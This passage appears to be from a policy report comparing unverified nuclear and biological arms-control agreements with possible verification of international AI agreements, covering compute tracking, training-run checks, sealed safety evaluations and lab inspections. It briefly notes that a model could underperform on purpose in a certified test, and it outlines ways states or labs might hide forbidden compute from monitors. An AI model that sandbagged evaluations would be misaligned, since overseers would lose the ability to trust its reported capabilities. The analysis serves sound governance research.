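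In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Firm evidence about the wider Soviet biological weapons programme came only ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then went to Sverdlovsk and mapped where the victims had been, finding that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

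The Soviet Union therefore broke the convention for well over a decade before outsiders could prove it, even though an accident at one of its laboratories had killed dozens of people in a large city. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped their own program. Their disbelief can't fully explain the violations, since Soviet leaders also thought the weapons useful. But without verification, the United States had no way to prove that it was keeping its promise, a problem that is easy to overlook.

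Members later tried to strengthen the convention, agreeing in 1986 to exchange information each year about their defensive research and their most secure laboratories. In 1991 the United States blocked formal negotiations on verification but accepted a study by government experts, known as VEREX. The experts looked at 21 possible measures, from declarations to inspections, and found that none would be enough alone but some combinations might help. Their report led to negotiations on a binding protocol. The negotiators' instructions called for measures that were "reliable" and also "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2025), which are hard to combine in biology.

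Talks on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention had run since 1995 when the United States rejected the draft in July 2001 (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part had accepted the text as a basis for a final decision. The United States objected that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put military and commercial secrets at risk, according to an official US account, International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). That December, the Arms Control Association reports, the United States was the only country that wanted to end the negotiating group's mandate altogether.

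Changing the detection rate in the earlier example shows how strong the first objection is. If inspections catch 80 per cent of cheats, a clean result can raise confidence in a rival from 50 to 83 per cent, but if they catch only 20 per cent, it raises confidence to just 56 per cent. Weak inspections still make cheating harder, as Herter argued about nuclear tests, but they provide little assurance. The suspicions have continued, and in April 2025 the State Department raised concerns about research in Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to The Washington Times (2025).

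### SALT and watching without inspectors

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, produced two rounds of agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The first, in 1972, limited missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The second, in 1979, capped the total number of missile launchers and bombers. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors, so each side monitored the other with its own national technical means.

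The "national technical means" used to monitor SALT included satellites that photographed missile silos, and ships, aircraft and ground stations that picked up *telemetry*, the data a missile sends back to its makers during a test flight. Telemetry can reveal how heavy a load the missile can carry. The negotiators never defined "national technical means", partly because American officials feared that the Soviet Union would object to any public mention of spy satellites. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's equipment and not to deliberately conceal what that equipment was meant to detect. SALT is therefore on the border between monitoring and verification, since each side did its own watching but both had agreed not to obstruct it.

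The negotiators also chose limits that their monitoring equipment could check. A satellite can count silos and submarines but can't see how many warheads are inside a missile, so the first agreement limited launchers. The second also restricted missiles with several warheads. To avoid having to look inside, it counted every launcher for a type of missile as holding a multiple-warhead missile if either side had ever tested that type with more than one warhead.

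This worked fairly well for what the two sides could see. The 1972 freeze expired in 1977, and the US Senate never ratified the 1979 agreement, which lost support after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both governments still kept broadly within the main limits until 1986, and the Soviet Union retired older submarines and silos as it added new ones. The Reagan administration then accused the Soviet Union of violations, gave up the limits and openly exceeded one of them. By then, both sides had added thousands of warheads to the missiles they were allowed to keep.

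Satellites also detected the clearest violation. The treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space, and didn't admit the violation until 1989. Satellites had exposed the radar, but resolving the matter took six more years and a change of Soviet leadership.

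### Matching cuts in 1991 and 1992

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use on or near the battlefield) off its ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft. Bush would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but he invited Mikhail Gorbachev to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. By comparison, START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the two countries signed in July 1991, took nine years to negotiate.

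The pledges, called the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, covered thousands of tactical nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, the United States had nearly 5,000 tactical weapons overseas in 1991, and estimates of the Soviet arsenal ranged from 12,000 to almost 21,700. The United States destroyed about 2,000 nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles, and by the mid-1990s its tactical stockpile was below 1,000. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by the agreed date, even though the Soviet Union had broken up in the meantime.

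Russia has published little evidence of its own cuts. The next table compares its pledges with the figures a Russian general gave in 2007.

| Tactical warheads for | Pledged cut | Cut claimed in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | all | pledge restated, no figure |
| Air and missile defence | half | 60% |
| Navy | one third | 30%, for nuclear submarines |
| Air force | half | 50% |

In 2018 the Russian foreign ministry put the overall cut at 75 per cent. If the Soviet Union had started with at least 12,000 warheads, that would leave at least 3,000, but outside experts put the total in 2017 at about 1,850. Either the original estimates were too high or the two figures count different things. Nobody knew how many warheads there were at the start, so the percentage is little help in working out how many remain.

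American judgements of Russia's compliance have also varied. The State Department complained in 2005 that Russia wouldn't report on several types of weapon, but didn't raise the matter in 2017. In 2020 it concluded that Russia no longer felt bound to eliminate all the warheads for its ground forces. Two years later it found Russia in compliance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Russia may have changed its behaviour, but it is at least as likely that American officials read ambiguous evidence differently. The presidents had made their pledges in speeches and never defined "eliminate" or agreed on any checks, so the United States had to rely mainly on its own intelligence.

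The American side of the bargain is easier to explain. According to NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear risks, a study by the military's Joint Staff had recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive, troublesome and largely obsolete. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff strongly disagreed. In August 1991, a failed coup in Moscow convinced Bush that instability there was a serious threat. Giving up weapons that some of his own commanders no longer wanted was a small concession for getting the Soviet Union to put thousands of warheads under better guard.

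As its conventional forces weakened after 1991, Russia came to value tactical nuclear weapons as a counterweight to NATO's larger armies, and the chief of its general staff openly described them this way in 2008. American doubts have centred on Russia's pledge to eliminate warheads for its ground forces, weapons for which it had found a new use. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) reassessed the pledges when formal arms control was unravelling, which made quick unilateral cuts look attractive again.

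### The Moscow Treaty

In the Moscow Treaty of May 2002, the United States and Russia each agreed to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 long-range nuclear warheads deployed by the end of 2012. Neither had to destroy a warhead or follow a timetable. The treaty expired on the day the limit took effect, so it is hard to see how either country could have violated the limit while the treaty was in force.

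Several senators objected that the treaty had no way to check the reductions, but officials largely played down their concerns, Arms Control Today reported. Secretary of State Powell (2002) cited the "new strategic relationship" with Russia when he asked the Senate for its support. George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had each planned deep cuts anyway. Bush had announced the American figures six months earlier and would have been content with a handshake, but Putin wanted a written treaty.

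The Moscow Treaty's lack of inspections was also less risky than it looked, because inspectors were still visiting missile bases under START, a separate treaty with different counting rules. NTI's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty* quotes a joint declaration that START's provisions would be the "foundation for providing confidence, transparency, and predictability". When the Senate approved the Moscow Treaty, it required regular reports on what START inspections had revealed and whether the two sides would extend them, according to the text published by the Arms Control Association. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2011) notes that the Moscow Treaty's own commission met less often than planned because there was little to discuss.

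START expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, didn't take effect until February 2011. During those 14 months neither country could inspect the other. In the first exchange of figures under New START, the United States reported 1,800 deployed warheads and Russia reported 1,537. New START's counting rules differed slightly from the Moscow Treaty's, but both countries were clearly below the Moscow Treaty's upper limit nearly two years before the deadline. In this unusual case, checks under one agreement later confirmed that both sides had kept another.

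### "Trust, but verify"

Ronald Reagan often quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", including when he and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. As policy, it meant that the United States would sign agreements with a government it distrusted if it could check that the other side complied. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's bases, which the Soviet Union had refused to allow for decades.

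Those inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the ban continued without them. In May 2013 the United States told Russia that it had evidence of a forbidden cruise missile. By the American account, Russia acted as though it didn't know which missile was meant until an American official published its Russian name in November 2017. Russia then acknowledged the missile but denied that its range was illegal. In January 2019 it presented its case in Moscow, displaying a launcher and a canister but no missile. No display could have shown how far the missile had flown. The United States left the treaty that August.

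The dispute shows a difference between monitoring and verification. American intelligence could detect the violation, but the United States couldn't share all its evidence without revealing how it was collected, and it suspected that Russia was asking for details to find that out. Evidence from an agreed inspection is available to both sides from the start, so it is harder to deny, although a government that has decided to cheat can still ignore it.

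New START is a more recent test. The last inspections under the treaty took place in March 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year. In *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Liang (2026) reports that Donald Trump called the offer a good idea but that the United States never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia was keeping to the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

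The United States and Russia had reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, but Christopher Yeaw, the American official responsible for arms control, said "I know of no such agreement", according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026). Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that by August the two countries had gone six months without any nuclear arms control. The leaders of Russia, the United States and China promised in November to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Even so, Russia's deputy foreign minister saw no grounds for formal talks, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

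Restraint of this kind depends on each side believing that the other is still holding back, as in a stag hunt. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned the Senate that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster. American officials also want any new agreement to deal with China's growing arsenal, but China refuses to join disarmament talks for now.

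### Why some promises held

Restraint might last without inspections for three obvious reasons: each side wanted it anyway, each could see if the other cheated, or cheating would have gained little. The table compares the five original cases with these explanations.

| Case | Did each side want restraint anyway? | Could the other side see a breach? | Gain from a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
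| Test moratorium | Leaders partly, their militaries no | Yes, except for small underground tests | Large, for a long series | Held for 34 months, then ended openly |
| Biological Weapons Convention | United States yes, Soviet Union no | Hardly | Small to Americans, large to Soviet leaders | Soviet Union cheated from early on |
| SALT | Partly | Launchers and radars yes, warheads no | Small for each extra launcher | Main limits mostly held while warheads multiplied |
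| Initiatives of 1991–92 | United States largely, Russia less over time | Only in part | Modest | Deep cuts, with doubts about Russia's |
| Moscow Treaty | Yes | Yes until 2009, through START | Small | Both sides met it early |

The first explanation fits best. The United States kept to the biological ban, the 1991 pledges and the Moscow Treaty, all of which it wanted for its own reasons. In each case there is earlier evidence of what it wanted, such as the 1969 decision on biological weapons or the Joint Staff's study, so we don't have to infer its motives from its compliance, which would be circular. But preferences change. Russia probably did want to reduce its tactical arsenal in 1991, when it was struggling to guard it.

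Visibility discouraged secret cheating but couldn't stop a government from walking out, as Khrushchev did in 1961 and Reagan did in 1986. It also pushed competition towards whatever the other side couldn't see or the agreements didn't restrict, such as extra warheads under SALT and underground tests after 1963. Still, although neither superpower wanted to stop competing in nuclear weapons, both restrained themselves for years in the areas the other could watch. That is fairly good evidence that monitoring can support restraint without inspectors.

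A country deciding whether to cheat weighs its own estimate of the gain. American officials thought biological weapons were nearly useless to a nuclear power and seem to have assumed that others would agree, but Soviet leaders disagreed. In the terms of the LessWrong model, the United States knew its own payoffs but only guessed the Soviet Union's.

A fourth explanation is that good relations may produce both unverified agreements and compliance with them, so that the form of an agreement matters less than when the parties sign it. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* observes that progress on agreements often depended on the wider relationship. The Berlin crisis preceded the end of the test moratorium, and the invasion of Afghanistan kept the second SALT treaty from being ratified. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), a US government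 paper, finds that American assessments of Soviet and Russian compliance also changed as relations moved from Cold War tension to relaxation and back. Those assessments may partly reflect bias, because officials are quicker to accuse Russia of cheating when relations are bad.

### What five cases cannot prove

All five cases involve the same two rivals, and all were chosen because they lacked inspections. Governments are most likely to forgo inspections when they expect little cheating, so the Moscow Treaty's success is weak evidence about agreements where they expect more. No one can know how inspections would have changed the outcomes. A test moratorium with inspections might have lasted longer, or the two sides might never have agreed to begin one.

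The lack of inspections creates a less obvious bias, because undetected cheating gets counted as compliance. An observer listing successful unverified agreements in 1978 would probably have included the Biological Weapons Convention, because nobody had yet proved that the Soviet Union was breaking it. Any tally of such agreements therefore makes them look more successful than they were, especially where monitoring was worst.

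This history counts against the view that rivals can never restrain themselves without inspections. The test moratorium lasted almost three years although powerful people on both sides wanted to end it, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty has lasted for more than 60. But in both cases each side could detect most breaches from outside. None of the five cases clearly shows two rivals resisting a strong temptation to cheat when neither could see what the other was doing. The Biological Weapons Convention comes closest to testing that, and the Soviet Union began violating it almost at once.

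### Where AI differs

An agreement on AI would probably combine features of several of these cases. Large data centres, like missile silos, are hard to hide from satellites. The work inside them is harder to identify, as it was at Biopreparat, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve customers with a permitted one. Software is also harder to count than warheads. Russia could have let observers watch it dismantle a nuclear shell, but a developer that deletes a model in front of observers may have kept a copy.

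AI developers are private companies, and there are more than two of them. France and China stayed outside the Limited Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, but the superpowers could tolerate this because both countries were far behind. A leading AI laboratory might not be able to ignore a competitor a few months behind. One advantage is that employees of private companies can resign and talk. It took a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, to expose the Soviet biological programme, and an engineer who leaves a laboratory in California takes a much smaller risk than he did. Employees' freedom to talk would help less with a secret government project.

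The greatest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how fast they change. Six years passed between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Soviet admission, and six between the first American complaint about Russia's cruise missile and the end of the treaty that covered it. The nuclear balance changed slowly enough for both sides to survive such delays. If AI systems can improve greatly within months, a developer might win the race while its rivals were still arguing about the evidence. The test moratorium also suggests that preparation during a pause is a risk. A laboratory could honour a pause in training while stockpiling chips, data and research ideas for when it ended. Its rivals would have seen no violation, but they would start from behind when training resumed.

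It is also hard to think of an AI equivalent of the nuclear artillery shell, a weapon its own army was glad to give up. Using AI to make biological weapons might qualify, and Amodei thought a ban on that was the easiest kind of agreement. General capability doesn't qualify, because companies are selling it and governments want it.

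## What can be checked about an AI developer

Rivals that agree on a limit may still fail to agree on how to check it, because monitoring thorough enough to assure one side that its rival is complying may also show it how to defeat that rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control.

### Between too little and too much

In their model, state B can try to arm in secret, and the deal ends if state A detects the attempt. A is more likely to detect it if B admits inspectors than if A relies on its own intelligence. But inspectors may also discover where B is weak, which would help A in a war or an arms race.

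A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Under what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B would lose by trying it. Under the security requirement, A must not learn so much that it would rather exploit its knowledge than keep the deal. If A's own intelligence already satisfies the transparency requirement, A and B can make a "closed deal" without inspectors.

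Suppose a lasting peace is worth 100 to the two states together. A conflict now would give A 50 and B 40, wasting 10, but B would get 80 if it had already armed. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, and both states discount the future by 1 per cent per period. If A gives B the whole 10 saved by avoiding conflict, a closed deal works as long as A detects at least 22 per cent of attempts. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success, A would have to detect 62 per cent.

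Now suppose A can detect nothing without inspectors. The table shows what happens if better detection also raises A's payoff from a conflict and lowers B's by the same amount.

| A's gain in a conflict per 10 points of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that is safe for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | no limit |
| 1 | 25% | 70% |
| 4 | 40% | 18% |

In the last row, no level of inspection works. The values in the second column rise because a stronger A has less reason to be generous to B, so A has to deter cheating by detecting more of it. If inspections reveal nothing else of value, some deal is always possible, no matter how tempting cheating is.

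Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that had hidden the programmes. The same office guarded Saddam's life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. (Their distrust wasn't baseless, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.)

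A narrower check can sometimes confirm compliance while protecting secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, but later realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. Negotiators settled on more limited inspections for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. At one production plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

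For AI, the trade-off depends on what else inspectors would find on site. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and some military work. In a talk, *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, the political scientist Robert Trager makes a related distinction between verifying a system you control and verifying one that somebody else controls. A developer may know that it ran every safety test it promised and still be unable to prove this to a suspicious rival.

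### Large computing sites

Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and its owner has to buy chips and electricity from suppliers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. A guest article in AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), argues that the United States and China could use suppliers' production and sales records to count the chips in existence, then compare the total with the chips at declared sites. But the suppliers would have to be made to hand over their records, and the United States probably has more influence over them than China does.

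Inspecting a declared site needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Auditors can also direct a live video tour remotely, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes as relatively established but relatively invasive. Either method may show inspectors how the owner protects the chips as well as how many there are.

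Undeclared computing is harder to find. A cheat could hide chips behind the electricity meter of a larger business. A group of about 2,000 chips draws 3.3 megawatts, and *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that there are fewer than a thousand sites where this would be less than a fifth of the total load. Smaller groups would fit in more places, but a cheat would need more of them to complete a large training run.

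Splitting the chips among several sites makes each group harder to notice from its power use but can make the project easier to find. If a cheating developer has used ten of 1,000 possible sites, inspectors who visit 205 at random have a 90 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the ten. If all the chips are at one site, inspectors would have to visit 900 for the same chance.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on how much the potential cheater thinks it would gain or lose. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty exceeds the chance of escaping multiplied by the gain. A government that thought the gain was nine times the penalty would be deterred only by a chance of detection above 90 per cent. It might well think this if it expected superintelligence to settle its rivalry for good.

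### Training runs

A nuclear inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Computations leave no such trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, so an inspector visiting an AI developer can't tell what its chips were doing last week. Nuclear inspectors can also schedule their visits based on how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb, but nobody can predict AI progress well enough to set a similar schedule.

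In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s, each running at 40 per cent of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take around five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would initially have ongoing physical access to the chips at monitored sites.

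A less intrusive method is to limit communication between chips, which have to exchange a great deal of data to train a large model together. An agreement could allow each chip to communicate quickly with only a small group, such as 128 others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as perhaps one of the most effective options if states need verification soon, because it works with existing technology and inspectors don't have to see any code. But developers are finding ways to train with less communication between groups. Other outward signs of training, such as power use, are easier to fake. A cheat might accept 20 per cent slower training to make the activity look like ordinary use.

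To prove that it has not trained a forbidden model, a developer has to account for everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could produce a receipt for each job and show that the jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design that records a fingerprint (a short code that changes if the data does) of all the data that enters or leaves a group of chips. The verifier could later pick jobs at random and have them rerun in a sealed room that releases only a verdict.

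If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the work broke the rules. That is good evidence about most of a site, but at a site with a million chips, 1 per cent is still 10,000 chips. Rerunning part of a training run is harder than rerunning an answer to a customer, because chips in training depend on each other's results. Neither method covers chips at a secret site.

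Ammann and collaborators have proposed chips with a secure processor that checks each computation against agreed rules and blocks forbidden ones. Such chips could reveal very little to a rival, but it isn't clear that anyone could build them to withstand a determined government. Among experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic thought hardware of this kind could be in production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

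### Released models and safety tests

Rivals can test a model on sale, but they can't be certain the developer won't alter it afterwards. They also can't tell from the product how carefully the developer tested it before release.

Checking a safety test usually requires the developer to show its model to an evaluator, or the evaluator to show its questions to the developer. A *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a processor that runs agreed code and certifies the result, could keep both the model and the questions private. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests this way, which would also let users confirm that they are using the model that passed.

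In November 2026, *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reported the first successful use of such a method on a proprietary model near the frontier. The evaluators' questions and the developer's model both stayed private. The trial took a lot of human coordination, and the largest models will need sealed environments that span many machines. Rival companies could perhaps use this method fairly soon, but it is less suitable for rival states because, according to the UN board, some governments could probably break the seal. A purely mathematical proof would remove the need to trust the processor, but *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the computation required as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

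Even a perfect certificate shows only that a particular model gave particular answers. The model may have underperformed on purpose, and the developer may have another model that it never submitted. Rivals can also learn from detailed scores how far the developer has progressed, which is the problem in Ding's model of warnings. They would learn less from a certificate showing only that the model passed an agreed test.

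Trager believes checks on developers' conduct are needed even if safety research goes well. If someone finds a way to make AI safer at every level of performance, competing developers may use the improvement to push performance further and end up taking similar risks. They might keep the extra safety if each could be sure the others were too.

### Risk assessments and research

Inspectors could check company leaders' beliefs about the danger only indirectly, by reading their emails and comparing their private statements with their public ones. The AI Frontiers article proposes a similar approach, which it calls *whole-lab inspection*. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading laboratories in each other's countries, with permission to read internal messages, code and records of computer use, and to question staff. The article argues that inspections wouldn't have to wait for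 new technology because laboratories already keep most of these records.

Inspectors with that much access could probably detect a large forbidden training run, but they would learn less about what the developer thinks the risks are. Once rivals could read internal risk estimates, staff might start writing them with rivals in mind. A whistleblower could expose an outright lie but couldn't prove that an estimate was honest.

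Research is even harder to monitor than training, but a long agreement could fail if it doesn't control research to some degree. Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years and 14 in six, and their treaty would let anyone keep 14 chips unmonitored. The treaty therefore restricts research too. They expect this to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

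A later survey, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), lists 28 possible mechanisms for verifying such restrictions, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready to use, and Scher accepts that some may prove undesirable. These mechanisms would also expose the most valuable secrets, because an inspector who understands a new idea well enough to judge whether it is allowed can take it back to their own side.

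The AI Frontiers article argues that states can steal these secrets anyway, through spies, cyberattacks and staff who change jobs. That is a fair point about research ideas, but inspectors would also learn where a laboratory was vulnerable, which is what Saddam Hussein feared about inspections of his palaces. The same article suggests that if a country refused inspections, its rival could slow it down by corrupting its training data or attacking its chips. An inspector who had spent a year inside the laboratory would know how to do both.

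### Choosing terms that are easy to watch

Negotiators can avoid much of this by limiting something visible. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build, usually in the open. They needed no inspectors because spies and newspapers could keep count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspections would reveal how few supplies it had.

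Model release dates are even easier to see. A LessWrong post, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, proposes a minimum gap between a laboratory's major releases that would grow after each one, for example by two weeks, up to an agreed maximum. If a laboratory that released a model every six weeks had to wait eight weeks for the next, then ten, and so on up to 24, its next nine releases would take 144 weeks instead of 54. The companies would still have to define a major release, which, according to the post, would probably require thresholds for computing power or capability.

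Such a rule would give developers more time for testing and reduce the pressure to rush a product out. It wouldn't slow training, because a laboratory could keep improving its models during the gap, use them internally and release a bigger advance at the end. The rule therefore helps with dangers that begin when the public gets a model, but not with those that arise inside the laboratory.

A broader ban can also be easier to check than a narrow one. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the powers could have banned all motor vehicles between the wars, so that nobody had to tell army lorries from civilian ones. Such a ban would have severely disrupted ordinary life. Similarly, if all new data centres above a certain size were banned, inspectors would not need to work out what each was for, but the ban would also block harmless uses of AI.

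In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe want governments to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware. They compare this with the Cold War, when the superpowers put long-range missiles in underground silos and launched civilian rockets from pads on the surface. They propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies set the standards. This could help states limit AI weapons, but it would do little about a civilian company training a model that nobody could control.

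### Is verification within reach?

Vaynman and Volpe think arms control over AI itself will fail. They place AI in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look alike and are so intertwined that inspectors couldn't check one without exposing the other. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's army, but inspectors checking a general-purpose AI model might need to see its algorithms, training data and the plans for its use.

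Others are much more optimistic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors believe their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because much of the optimism is about whether checks would catch cheating, while Vaynman and Volpe mainly ask whether a state could safely admit inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, examines technical feasibility and explicitly leaves out objections based on sovereignty or commercial secrecy. The dead-zone argument is strong for research and the contents of models, but weaker for large computing sites, which, like nuclear plants, are conspicuous and few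 in number. Sealed tests and rerun calculations could shrink the dead zone, but no two hostile states have yet relied on them.

The missile talks of the 1980s are mildly encouraging, because within a few years negotiators designed inspections narrow enough that both superpowers came to see them as safe. Rivals could begin similar work on AI before agreeing to any limits. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) conclude in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that joint research on verification is one of the safer options. For instance, a method for proving how much computation a training run used is unlikely to make anyone's AI more capable.

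Joint research on verification hardware could reveal sensitive details of each side's chips, and a partner could plant a hidden flaw that later let it fake compliance. Publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce the risk of sabotage. Such cooperation has a precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check nuclear limits. Each side would also have more reason to trust a device it had helped design. A state can help develop an inspection method without exposing its own laboratories, but it would expose them once it let a rival use the method there.

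### What rivals could agree on without access

Some terms would work as closed deals, using only what each side could learn without the other's help.

| Term | What a rival could see | Is outside knowledge enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum gap between releases | Dates, and the models themselves | Yes, given an agreed definition of a major release |
| No new data centres above a very large size | Construction and power supply | Probably |
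| Safety tests before release | Published results, which it can try to reproduce on the released model | Only partly |
| No training run above a set size | Very little | No |
| Limits on research | Publications, hiring and leaks | No |

A ban on very large new data centres would be the most similar to the naval treaties. A side that cheated would need many months to build one, and its rival could respond before the data centre opened. Monitoring from outside would be less reliable if the cheating side spread the same chips over many small sites, or if one country was much more secretive than the other. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside, so China might accept a closed deal that the United States considered too risky.

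Even if everyone complied with a freeze that rivals could check from outside, existing data centres could go on training new models. If algorithms kept improving at the rate in the treaty draft, after two years the same chips could train a model that would have needed nine times as many chips at the start. The freeze would therefore slow AI development without stopping it.

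## What companies and governments have done without verification

No rival developers are publicly known to have agreed even to terms they could monitor from outside, such as a minimum gap between releases. Companies have instead published safety policies, tested each other's models and held back products, while the American and Chinese governments have issued statements. These actions are evidence of what happens without verification only where a rival learned something from them, had reason to believe it, and then acted differently.

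### Policies that depend on what rivals do

The leading AI companies publish policies on how they will handle increasingly dangerous models, and each has had to decide what to do if a competitor is less careful.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. But OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that adjusting didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In May 2026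 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI 2026), though in August it promised to revise it.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some precautions to the whole industry, because they would do little good unless everyone took them, and warned that it might not adopt them itself unless others did.

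Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic won't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone, but it makes three commitments that depend on what it knows about competitors.

| What Anthropic would have to know | What it would then do |
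|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
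| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for the same cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

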